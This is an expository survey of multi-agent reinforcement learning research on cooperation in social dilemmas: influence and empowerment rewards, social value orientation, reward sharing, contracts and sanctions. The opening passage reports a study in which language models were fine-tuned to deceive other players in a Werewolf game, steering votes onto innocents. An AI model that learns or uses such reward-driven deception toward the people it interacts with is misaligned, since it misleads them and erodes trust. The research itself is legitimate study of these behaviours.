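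Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, asked what would happen if an agent competing with the rest of its group could still influence them. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, tested a similar case with five small language models. In the game One Night Werewolf, players talk and then vote on who the hidden Werewolf is. The trained model played the Minion, who knows the Werewolf's identity and wins if the Werewolf does. It earned reward when the others voted for an innocent player of its choice and spared the Werewolf.

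All five models became better at misdirecting votes, and each raised the win rate of the Werewolf's side, by between 4 and 48 per cent. The reward was for one particular outcome, whereas Jaques and colleagues rewarded any change in behaviour. The other players were fixed models, so they could not learn to distrust the Minion. The experiment confirms the worry about one-off lies but does not show whether listeners that learn would stop them.

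An agent that tries to influence its allies can hurt its own side if it does not know what they should do. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues told models on the good side of a Werewolf game to plan how to sway the others. One model's win rate fell from 21 to 12 per cent. When they also told it to keep track of who the wolves might be, its win rate rose to 34 per cent.

### The search for a reproduction

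No independent reproduction of the Cleanup and Harvest scores appears to have been published. The closest attempt is a master's thesis by Heemskerk (2020), *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which combined empowerment with curiosity in both games. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic motivation changed the results. But he used PPO instead of A3C and did not tune its settings, and PPO failed in Harvest with or without intrinsic motivation.

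The public code for the two games, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues, 2019), does not settle the matter either. Its notes give results only for untuned PPO and describe A3C as untested.

In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) often saw agents fail to use a message channel at all, a problem that could make results with messages hard to repeat. If the speaker sends random symbols and the listener ignores them, neither may have a reason to change, even when their interests are identical. To get communication started, the researchers added one training term that encourages the speaker to send different messages in different situations, and another that encourages the listener to react to them. By contrast, a reward for influence gives the speaker nothing while the listener ignores every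 message. The researchers also warn that most ways of reacting to messages do not help with the task, so influence is at best a first step towards useful communication.

Later researchers have mostly used influence rewards among teammates. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates the agents' influence on key parts of a shared task, and *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) uses influence to encourage exploration. Some newer designs no longer reward influence for its own sake. *MAGIC* (2026) criticises an earlier influence reward for failing to separate helpful effects from harmful ones, and *CARGO* (2026), on cooperative driving, rewards an agent's influence on others' actions together with the benefit of those actions to the team. Combining the two fixes the dead-end problem but requires a team reward, and agents with a common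 reward have no social dilemma to overcome.

### Giving another agent more choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tried a motive much closer to helpfulness. A helper earns reward for increasing the choices open to another agent, the leader, without knowing what the leader wants. They measured choice in three ways:

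- the number of states the leader can reach within n steps;
- the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which also takes into account how likely each state is;
- the entropy of the leader's next action, which is the easiest to calculate.

In one of their worlds, a door separates the leader from an apple and stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Opening the door increases the number of places the leader can reach, so the helper has a reason to stand on the switch even though it gets no apple. Across three kinds of environment, such helpers did about as well as agents trained directly on the leader's reward, and sometimes better. The researchers also report cases in which giving the leader more choice led to worse results.

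Rewarding a helper for the entropy of j's next action can encourage the opposite of what the influence reward does. In the example with two signals, uncertainty about j's next move is 0.69 nats before the signal and 0.33 after it. The influence reward is the difference, 0.37 when calculated from unrounded values, so k gains by making j's response to its signal more predictable. The helper would gain by keeping j's options open. That can also be a mistake, because an agent heading straight for an apple has little entropy in its next action but needs no help.

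Giving one agent more choices may also leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps a user in a small grid that also contains a bystander. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts and trained assistants in them either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help reach it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less control over its future than it had with an assistant that acted at random.

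| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had a reason to harm the bystander, but some pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal, and others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it did nothing for the user. The assistants that inferred goals often froze the bystander, probably because its movements got in the user's way. The other assistants had less reason to freeze it, since their calculation of the user's empowerment allowed for a bystander that moved at random.

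Yang and colleagues varied motive and structure together, which few of the studies so far have done. The assistant's objective made no significant difference when the assistant could move only nearby boxes, but it made a large difference when the assistant could move any box or freeze the bystander. Motives therefore mattered most where the assistant had the most power. When the researchers rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained control in about half the layouts where it had previously lost control, but the user earned less.

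The balance of power also affects how agents behave when each pursues its own empowerment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) linked two pendulums with an elastic tendon and had each agent try to keep as much control as possible over its own pendulum. When one agent was much stronger, it swung its pendulum upright and held the other down. When their strengths were similar, both pendulums could end up upright. These agents calculated their actions instead of learning them, but as a structural realist would expect, the same motive led to domination or cooperation depending on the distribution of power.

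### Coordination or restraint

Jaques and colleagues infer from the higher collective returns that their agents had learned to cooperate better. In Cleanup and Harvest, however, a group can also earn more through better timing and information. An agent that can tell from a neighbour's movements when apples have grown wastes less time walking to an empty field, without giving anything up. Jaques and colleagues also argue that linking agents' actions reduces the noise in training, so the influence reward may have made learning easier too.

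Like the influence groups, groups of agents trained to count the others' rewards as well as their own earned more than selfish groups, but their earnings were very unequal. In every Cleanup solution that scored above 20, at least one agent earned nothing or lost points, as one would expect if some agents cleaned while others ate. The influence groups still beat their baselines on a measure that penalized unequal earnings. This may be because they shared the cleaning fairly, or because they improved their timing without any agent sacrificing much.

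We could distinguish these explanations by counting how often each agent cleaned and how often it left an apple unpicked in a patch where few remained, or by letting every agent see the whole map. If the influence reward gave no advantage once agents could find apples without their neighbours' help, then the agents had been sharing information, and they might be no more willing to hold back than selfish agents.

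## How much regard for others each game requires

An agent rewarded for influence has no stake in whether its neighbours eat. Researchers can give it one by making part of its reward depend on theirs, and they can vary the size of that part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma worked through earlier, a player cooperated unconditionally once the other player's reward made up more than a quarter of what it valued. The share needed varies a good deal from game to game, and it depends partly on which other agents are also rewarded this way.

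### When one considerate agent is enough

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) considered a designer who controls only one agent in a group. Their prosocial agents have the regard for others described earlier and place a share s of the weight on their own reward.

In the Stag Hunt used before (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0), regard for the partner lowers how confident a player must be that the partner will hunt:

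| Share s on own reward | Confidence needed before hunting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| Below 0.67 | None |

A player with s below two-thirds hunts regardless of what it expects its partner to do. A selfish partner that keeps meeting a hunter earns 4 by hunting and 3 by foraging, so it learns to hunt too. One considerate player is therefore enough to get both players to hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner would learn to exploit the considerate player instead.

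Peysakhovich and Lerer proved a general version of this result for two-player Stag Hunts. When either player has more regard for the other, the pair ends up hunting stag from a wider range of starting beliefs, and one player's regard is enough by itself once it reaches some level.

That level can be impractically high. In the matrix game used for training, hunting together earned each player 2, and foraging earned 1 whatever the other player did. If a lone hunter loses 4, a selfish player needs to be 83 per cent confident that the other will hunt before it hunts too. A player that weighs both rewards equally needs to be 42 per cent confident. It still needs some confidence because hunting alone brings the forager nothing extra. In training, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, though it did not guarantee a good outcome.

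The effect of a single prosocial agent also depends on how the agents are connected. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network. Each agent made one choice and played it against all its neighbours. When four agents were connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group hunted. When every agent was connected to every other, making one agent prosocial had little effect.

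In another five-player game, each agent chose how much effort to put into a project, and the lowest effort determined how much everyone benefited. The group coordinated poorly even when all five agents were prosocial. An agent that puts in more than the lowest effort reduces its own reward and helps nobody, so regard for the others gives it no reason to do more.

They also trained pairs of agents in small grid games. In one game, a young plant gave a reward of 1 to whoever picked it, and a mature plant gave 2 to both agents. Making one agent prosocial helped in this game, because even agents moving at random sometimes picked mature plants and discovered the benefit of waiting. It helped little in a game where a dangerous stag chased the nearest agent. The chased agent usually bumped into the stag alone and learned to avoid the stag, whether or not it cared about its partner. When both agents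 were prosocial, the second had a reason to join the hunt, because joining spared its partner the injury.

### Orientation as an angle

Social value orientation is a psychologists' measure of how a person trades their own reward against that of others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an intrinsic reward. They first describe how the group's rewards are divided, from agent i's point of view, as an angle:

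θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

An agent that has earned 4 while the others average 3 is at about 37°. Each agent has a target angle θ*, its orientation, and training maximises

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ* − θ|,

where w sets how much the agent minds missing its target. At 0° it wants all the reward for itself, at 45° it wants as much as the others get on average, and at 90° it wants the others to get everything. McKee and colleagues smoothed rewards over time before calculating the angle, as Hughes and colleagues had done for inequity aversion.

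The angle depends on how rewards are divided, not on how large they are. An agent with a target of 45° is as close to its target when everyone earns 1 as when everyone earns 10, so its motive is more like a preference for equality than concern for others' welfare.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. In uniform populations, every agent had the same orientation. In mixed populations, orientations varied around an average, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table gives the average collective return, followed in brackets by a measure of equality with a maximum of 1.

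| Population | Harvest with patches | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Agents that wanted equal rewards did little better than selfish ones, and in Cleanup they earned almost nothing. Uniform altruists earned far more, but most of the reward went to a few of them. Some agents have to eat the apples even when every agent wants the others to have them, and a small number of the altruists specialised in eating while most worked for the group.

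McKee and colleagues credit diversity with avoiding this split. In Harvest, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it earned 14.4 and 4.2. But they didn't train a uniform population at 75°, the average orientation at which mixed populations did best, so a high but not extreme orientation might explain much of the advantage. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of orientations helped slightly in Harvest when the average was high, and had no clear effect in Cleanup.

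Their evidence that orientation changes individual behaviour is stronger, because it includes direct observations of restraint and not just collective returns. In one successful mixed population per game, agents with higher angles more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other harvesters. In Cleanup they removed more waste and more often went to the river while there were still apples left.

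Guo and colleagues used the same formula in the nine games of *SocialJax*, with five target angles from 0° to 90°. In Coins, two players collect coins of two colours, and taking a coin of the other player's colour reduces that player's reward by 2. The collective return rose from 12 at 0° to 160 at 45°, and hardly changed after that. In Clean Up, the return was only 51 at 45° but 1,060 at 67.5°. In Gift Refinement, where a token triples when one agent gives it to another, the return barely changed until the angle reached 90°.

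Too much regard for others can also waste apples. In the open version of Harvest, agents with a target of 90° left about 38 apples standing and collected 255, while agents trained on the group's total reward left 24 and collected 420. The 90° agents left some apples that the group could safely have eaten.

### Selfish agents in mixed company

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a different formula under the same name:

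reward = own reward × cos θ + average reward of the others × sin θ.

Here the angle sets weights instead of a target. At 45° the agent values its own reward and the others' average reward equally, and an increase in everybody's reward always makes it better off. A 45° orientation in this study is therefore a different motive from a 45° orientation in the study by McKee and colleagues.

Madhushani and colleagues trained groups of four agents with orientations of −15° (mildly spiteful), 0°, 60° and 75° in simulated versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents collected cooperative or defecting tokens before each encounter, and their payoffs depended on the mix they carried. Agents with higher angles carried a larger share of cooperative tokens. The researchers then froze these agents and trained a new, selfish agent to play against them.

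In Stag Hunt, the selfish newcomer learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, but one trained only with selfish partners learned to always defect. A selfish agent's restraint therefore depended on the motives of the agents around it, much as one envious agent had changed the behaviour of its selfish neighbours in Harvest. In Chicken, the selfish newcomer learned instead to give way to defectors and exploit cooperators.

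In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the newcomer defected against everyone. Their version of the game has T = 5, for which the limit on s worked out earlier was 0.60, or an angle of about 34° under their formula. Agents at −15° and 0° should therefore always defect, and agents at 60° and 75° should always cooperate. None of the four had a reason to make its cooperation conditional, so the newcomer lost nothing by exploiting the two cooperators.

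Learning to tell partners apart did not help newcomers much with unfamiliar partners. On a scale from 0 to 1, newcomers trained with a mix of partners scored 0.88 with unfamiliar partners in Stag Hunt, against 0.86 for those trained with selfish partners. They scored slightly lower than those trained with selfish partners in Chicken (0.70 against 0.75) and in the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.74 against 0.78).

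### Reward sharing compared with curiosity and influence

All these motives require an agent to know what rewards others receive. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) compared them with motives that an agent can calculate from its own observations, including the influence reward and a curiosity reward for reaching situations the agent predicted badly. Every group had five agents, and the researchers searched for the best settings for each method.

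In Clean Up, a group with mixed orientations averaging 75° did best by a large margin. Curious and influence-seeking agents did only slightly better than selfish ones, and influence had no advantage over curiosity. Across groups, the amount of waste removed correlated strongly with the collective return (r = 0.88). The curious and mixed groups both split into three agents that mostly cleaned and two that mostly ate, but the mixed group's agents were better at their jobs.

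The best uniform group in Clean Up had an orientation of only 30° and earned much less than the best mixed group. This supports McKee and colleagues' case for diversity, since here the researchers had tuned the uniform groups too.

In Harvest, most methods performed about equally well, and the best average for a mixed group was 15°, compared with 75° in Clean Up. A designer who used the best Clean Up setting in Harvest would have made the agents far more altruistic than necessary. But Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps, or about 1,000 Harvest episodes. The selfish agents of Perolat and colleagues took about 900 episodes to become good enough at harvesting to strip their orchard. If Xiang's agents learned similarly slowly, they may have looked restrained because they were still unskilled, and better-trained agents might need more than 15°.

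### The self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, defined a measure that allows comparisons between games. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent i ends up with

rᵢ′ = s rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] Σ rⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other agents. The self-interest level is the largest share each agent can keep while cooperation remains the better choice for all, whatever the others do. It is 3/4 for the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4 and 2/3 for both Chicken and Stag Hunt. The lowest possible level is 1/n, at which every agent simply maximises the group's total.

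This is a demanding standard. Selfish players who trust each other can cooperate in Stag Hunt with no exchange. The self-interest level measures how much regard for others players need to cooperate without that trust.

The share kept can be misleading when groups differ in size, because a player with more people to care about keeps a smaller share even if it weighs its own reward against each other player's in the same ratio. In Willis and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives the other player 3. If a cooperator's gift of 3 is split equally among all the others, the level falls from 0.75 with two players to 0.60 with three, and by the same calculation to 0.33 with seven. At each of these levels, a player weighs its own reward exactly three times as heavily as that of any one other player.

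In the public fund described earlier, players in larger groups do need more regard for each of the others. At the limits given there, a player can weigh its own reward nine times as heavily as another player's in a group of four, but only five times as heavily in a group of six.

In the version of the fund with two multipliers, cooperation returns in stages as players keep less of their own reward. Suppose four players have a dollar each and the multiplier drops from 3 to 2 after the first 50 cents. They contribute the first 50 cents when they keep less than 0.75 of their reward, and the rest only when they keep less than 0.5. A group's total reward can therefore improve well before its members cooperate fully.

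The regard for others a game requires also depends on who affects whom. Willis and colleagues describe three players in a ring, where each cooperator gives 3 to the next player only. If players divide the reward they give up equally between the other two, they can keep 0.60 of their reward. If each instead gives that whole share to the one player whose choice affects its own reward, they can keep 0.75.

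Willis and colleagues present the exchange as a contract rather than as altruism. Training would be the same either way, but a contract needs consent, and in Chicken a player who expects the other to give way would do better by refusing to sign.

### Lowering self-interest in a simulated orchard

The same researchers extended the measure to simulated worlds in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. Agents there have no single cooperative action that an experimenter could compare with defection, so the researchers looked for the largest share at which independent learners achieved about the best total they ever reached. Their method had three steps:

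1. Train one selfish agent alone, then add selfish agents one at a time, with 9,000 episodes of training at each group size.
2. Starting from the full selfish group, introduce reward exchange and lower s in stages, again with 9,000 episodes at each stage.
3. Repeat this with five random seeds, and choose the largest s whose average total is not statistically worse than the best.

The experiment started with selfish agents to make the test difficult. If agents already used to grabbing apples switch to cooperation at a given value of s, it is more likely that any group would end up cooperating at that value.

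In the first step, selfish agents in Commons Harvest sustained the orchard in groups of two, three and four. Groups of five to seven, with the same motives, quickly ate every apple and nothing grew back. The researchers explain that each agent bears a smaller part of the future loss when more agents share it. But the orchard was no bigger for seven agents than for two, so there was also less fruit per agent in larger groups.

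The second step kept seven agents in the same orchard and changed only the exchange. The table shows the average collective return at the end of training.

| Share kept (s) | Own reward's weight relative to one other's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 | 4,289 |

In Commons Harvest, all five runs had recovered when the share of weight on an agent's own reward was 0.29, but not when it was 0.33. An agent could therefore weigh its own reward about two and a half times as heavily as any one neighbour's and still hold back. In Clean Up, the estimated share was 0.25, which corresponds to weighing its own reward twice as heavily as any one neighbour's.

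The difference between the two games is less certain than the difference within each. The researchers rejected 0.29 for Clean Up because the total at that value was worse than the best total with a p-value of 0.06, below their cut-off of 0.10. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, the estimate for both games would have been 0.29.

In this orchard, motive and structure could substitute for each other. Reducing the number of selfish agents from seven to four prevented the collapse, and so did keeping seven and giving them enough regard for each other. A structural realist could fairly cite the first result, since the same selfish agents were restrained in one situation and destructive in another. But the second result contradicts any claim that motives make no difference when there are seven agents.

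A simple model of the orchard correctly predicts that agents in larger groups must keep a smaller share of their apples to hold back, but it overestimates the largest share they can keep. Suppose that taking one apple too many reduces the group's later harvest by L apples, and that all n agents share the loss equally. An agent that keeps a share s gains s from the apple and loses L/n, so it holds back if s is below L/n. Selfish agents held back in groups of four but not five, which puts L between about 4 and 5. For seven agents, the model therefore puts the limit on s between 0.57 and 0.71, roughly twice the measured limit.

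The starting points probably explain some of this gap. Groups of two to four began with an agent that had already learned restraint on its own, while the exchange began with seven agents that stripped every patch. When the others are stripping a patch, an apple left on the tree mostly feeds a neighbour instead of helping the patch regrow, so holding back achieves less. A further test started from agents that had trained alone. Groups that kept slightly more than the estimated limit also learned to cooperate, though more slowly, while fully selfish groups did not. Regard for others may therefore have to be stronger to repair a selfish group than to keep a restrained one from deteriorating.

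In Clean Up, the exchange changed who cleaned. In one recorded run, three selfish agents cleaned at the start of the episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when the apples had stopped growing. After training with exchange, one of them cleaned full-time and ate nothing, because it received part of the reward for every apple the others picked.

### A game where regard was not what was missing

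In Externality Mushrooms, the third game in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, five agents choose among mushrooms of different colours. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, divided among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, divided among the other four. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

Selfish agents were generally better off choosing green mushrooms, although the choice looks generous because a green mushroom gives an agent only 0.4 at once and a red one gives 1. After an agent chose green, more green mushrooms grew, other agents ate them, and everyone got a share. Reward exchange did not raise the total reward, which fell slightly as agents kept less of their own.

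Selfish agents that began training in a full group of five never learned this. They ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little reward, because the benefit of eating a green one came many steps later, when another agent ate. Agents that started alone and gradually gained companions did learn it, since a green mushroom gives its eater more reward in a smaller group. Here too, the obstacle was that cooperation was hard to learn, not that it required agents to give up too much reward. The researchers had applied the exchange to agents that had already learned the better policy, so giving them more regard for others could improve little.

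In the *SocialJax* version of the game, by contrast, Guo and colleagues found that exchange raised the collective return from 232 to 415. The rules differ somewhat, so the game may pose a real dilemma there. Alternatively, their agents, which did not have the gradual introduction, may have needed exchange to help them learn. Exchange rewards an agent immediately when a neighbour benefits, so the agent can learn the value of a green or blue mushroom much sooner than it would from regrowth. In that case, a designer could mistake a failure to learn for a lack of regard for others, and adding exchange would still raise the return.

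### Nine thresholds and what could move them

Guo and colleagues repeated the exchange in all nine of their games, using four weights on every other agent's reward relative to the agent's own: a quarter, a half, three-quarters and one. A weight of one amounts to a common reward. The table gives the smallest weight that achieved at least 95 per cent of the best return.

| Game | Weight needed on each other agent | Selfish return | Return at that weight | Return with a common reward |
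|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 0.25 | 446 | 727 | 726 |
| Coins | 0.5 | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Clean Up | 0.5 | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Mushrooms | 0.5 | 232 | 415 | 398 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with tokens | 0.5 | 144 | 260 | 227 |
| Harvest, two rooms with one entrance each | 0.75 | 71 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest, two rooms with two entrances each | 0.75 | 69 | 328 | 342 |
| Harvest, open | 1 | 67 | 420 | 420 |
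| Gift Refinement | 1 | 105 | 505 | 505 |

In Coop Mining, agents can dig iron alone or join others to dig gold, which gives each of them eight times the reward. A little regard for others is enough for agents to cooperate, because helping also benefits the helper. In Gift Refinement, the giver loses the token and the recipient keeps the tripled gift, so any preference an agent still has for its own reward discourages it from giving.

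Agents did much worse in Clean Up with a common reward than with a weight of one half. A common reward hides each agent's own contribution and lets an agent benefit from the others' work while doing nothing. The agents in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* also did best in both dilemmas when they kept more of their own reward than a common reward allows, so training agents with more regard for others does not always produce better results.

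The two studies agree on Clean Up, where a weight of one half is the same as valuing one's own reward twice as much as another's. They disagree on the open orchard, where a weight of 0.4 was enough for full recovery in the earlier study, but Guo and colleagues' agents reached only 283 of a possible 420 with a weight of one half. The studies used different maps, training schedules and tests for success. A threshold measures how much regard for others an environment requires, but it also depends on how the agents learn and where they start.

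*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* suggests measuring how greater scarcity and a way to punish offenders would change the threshold. No published study appears to have done this. The three versions of Harvest in *SocialJax* come closest, because they differ mainly in their walls. When agents put a weight of only a quarter on each other agent, groups collected 191 apples in the orchard with single-entrance rooms but 70 in the open orchard, hardly more than selfish agents did. Guo and colleagues suggest that restraint is harder without walls because one greedy agent can reach every patch. Selfish agents collected about 70 apples on all three maps, so the walls reduced the regard that agents needed for each other but did not remove the need for it.

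## Rules, sanctions and contracts among selfish learners

Besides changing the walls of an orchard, experimenters can leave the agents selfish and add an institution, such as a contract, a sanction or a public record of who cooperated. Structural realists blame conflict largely on anarchy, so they should expect an effective institution to produce restraint without any change in what the agents want.

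### Binding contracts

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) offers the most direct remedy. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. In an orchard, for example, a contract might take reward from an agent that eats an apple with few other apples nearby and divide it among the other agents. If all the other agents accept, the simulation makes the transfers automatically; otherwise, everyone plays under the original rules. A contract only moves reward between agents, so it can't raise the collective return without changing their behaviour.

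In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a very simple contract removes both greed and fear. Suppose a lone defector must transfer 1.5 points to the cooperator. Exploiting a cooperator then earns 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and cooperating with a defector earns 1.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Any transfer above 1 point has the same effect. If both players cooperate, no points are transferred.

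The paper proves a general version of this. It covers Markov games in which every agent can see the full state, and it requires a rich enough set of possible contracts. Under those conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (a set of plans from which no agent would gain by departing at any stage of the game) gives the group the highest total reward it could get. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

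1. Some contract makes the best group behaviour stable, because it charges any agent that departs from it more than the agent would gain.
2. The other agents accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than refusing.
3. The proposer keeps the rest of the gain, so it does best by proposing the contract that makes the total as large as possible.

A proof about equilibria does not guarantee that learners will find them, but in the experiments, selfish agents trained by reinforcement learning did learn to cooperate once they could sign contracts. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, reports tests of the method in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution management and a shared resource.

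A contract can produce an efficient but very unequal outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer could offer a contract under which a lone defector gives up 4 points and the other player gives the proposer 2 points whenever both cooperate. Both would then cooperate, and the proposer would earn 5 and the other player 1. A selfish player would also earn 1 without a contract, so it loses nothing by accepting, and a slightly better offer would give it a reason to sign. But a player with an envy weight α of 0.5 would value this outcome at 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 and refuse. Waltz thought it prudent for states to turn down bargains of this kind. The contract results therefore depend on selfish agents having no concern for relative gains.

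These contracts also depend on an enforcer that never fails and charges nothing. No agent can break a contract it has signed, because the simulation adjusts the rewards itself. Willis and colleagues point out that contracts over actions are also burdensome to write, because an agent would have to specify what it would agree to for every combination of actions in every state. If writing a contract has a cost, the agent incurs it at every step at which it enters one. Their own method, in which players exchange reward at a fixed rate, avoids this because it doesn't require them to specify actions. Willis and colleagues also describe a form of negotiated disarmament, in which players give up harmful actions or become less likely to use them. It improves the players' expected rewards but can't resolve every social dilemma.

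### Payments that change with the rewards

A contract with a fixed payment can stop working if the rewards change. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes ten times larger, the players still face the same dilemma, but exploiting a cooperator gains 10 points instead of 1, and a payment of 1.5 no longer deters anyone.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, address this with a method called DRIVE. It is a form of peer incentivisation, in which agents reward or penalise one another directly. The agents exchange differences in reward instead of fixed amounts:

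1. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that figure from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward.
4. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent from its own reward.

Suppose one player keeps exploiting the other in the original Prisoner's Dilemma. The defector reports a reward of 4, and the cooperator, which has been averaging 0, replies with 0 − 4 = −4. This swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with 0 and the cooperator with 4. Mutual cooperation still earns each player 3 and mutual defection 1. Cooperating is now the better choice whether the other player cooperates (3 rather than 0) or defects (4 rather than 1). If all payoffs grow tenfold, so does the difference, and cooperation remains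 the better choice.

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with ordinary selfish learning and three other methods: inequity aversion; MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value; and LIO, in which each agent learns how much to reward the others. They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and a version of Harvest with twelve. When rewards stayed the same, DRIVE had little advantage over MATE. Both outperformed the other methods in the larger games, with DRIVE slightly ahead in the four-agent coin game and MATE in Harvest.

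The methods differed much more when the researchers changed the scale of the rewards during training, using a steady increase, a decay, sudden steps or an irregular rise and fall. The first three hardly affected DRIVE's performance. Under the fourth, it dropped when rewards came close to zero and then recovered. MATE maintained its performance only in Harvest with the steady increase. Elsewhere it deteriorated, in some cases to below the level of selfish learning. LIO remained effective in the four-agent coin game but not in the others. Inequity-averse agents never outperformed selfish ones in the coin games. However, the researchers used penalty weights that Hughes and colleagues had chosen for different games, so this comparison may understate the benefit of inequity aversion.

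Every agent's reward changed in the same way at the same time, which is the easiest case for a method based on differences. If apples became worth more to only one agent, its neighbours would send it large negative differences even if it was cooperating. Inequity-averse agents had a similar problem when some of them earned more per apple than others. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes similar agents.

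A more serious weakness is that DRIVE relies on defectors to report themselves. A defector that stays silent keeps its 4 points, and the cooperator stays at 0. Altmann and colleagues argue that silence brings no stable advantage, because a silent agent gives up the benefits of the exchange. This is hard to accept in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since 4 is more than the 3 an honest cooperator earns, and the silent defector escapes any penalty in their own worked example. The exploited player could also exaggerate its loss to collect more. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation, and that no method relying on self-reports can punish an agent that defects and never reports. In larger groups, one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector, but only if the defector has first reported its reward.

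Under DRIVE, each agent applies the adjustment to its own reward and nothing in the environment forces it to, so the method is not quite the structural remedy it resembles. It is like a contract if someone outside the group guarantees that the agents follow it, and like a built-in motive if the designer programs them to.

### Getting selfish agents to punish

Without an outside enforcer, agents have to penalise each other, which creates another dilemma. Suppose that a punisher gives up 1 apple to penalise an overuser, and that this prevents a loss of 4 apples shared equally among a group of five. The group gains 3 apples overall, but the punisher loses 1 apple to save 0.8, so a selfish agent leaves the punishing to others. If all five reason this way, nobody punishes. The main objection to sanctions as a structural remedy is therefore that they seem to need either an agent that wants to punish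 or an outside power that covers the punisher's loss. In Harvest, envy made agents want to punish, so the group's restraint still depended on a social motive.

One response is to offer a bounty. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had agents eat berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous. About 100 steps after an agent eats a berry of that colour, every berry it eats is worth only 1 point. The delay makes it hard for agents to work out which berry is responsible.

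In some versions, eating the poisonous berry is taboo, and an agent that breaks the taboo is marked by a change of colour that the others can see. Any agent can fire a punishing beam, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If the target is marked, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Since a berry is worth 4 points, a selfish agent gains almost as much from punishing an offender as from eating four berries, but it loses 20 points if it punishes an innocent agent. Eating the taboo berry is not worthwhile if the chance of being punished is above about 11 per cent.

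Agents did better with this taboo than without it, because the fine came soon after the mistake while the poison took effect much later. Köster and colleagues then added a "silly rule", a second taboo on a harmless berry. In the middle stages of training, agents with this extra rule learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and they earned more as a result. The researchers attribute the improvement to extra practice at recognising a marked neighbour and hitting it with a beam, a skill that is the same whichever berry the neighbour ate.

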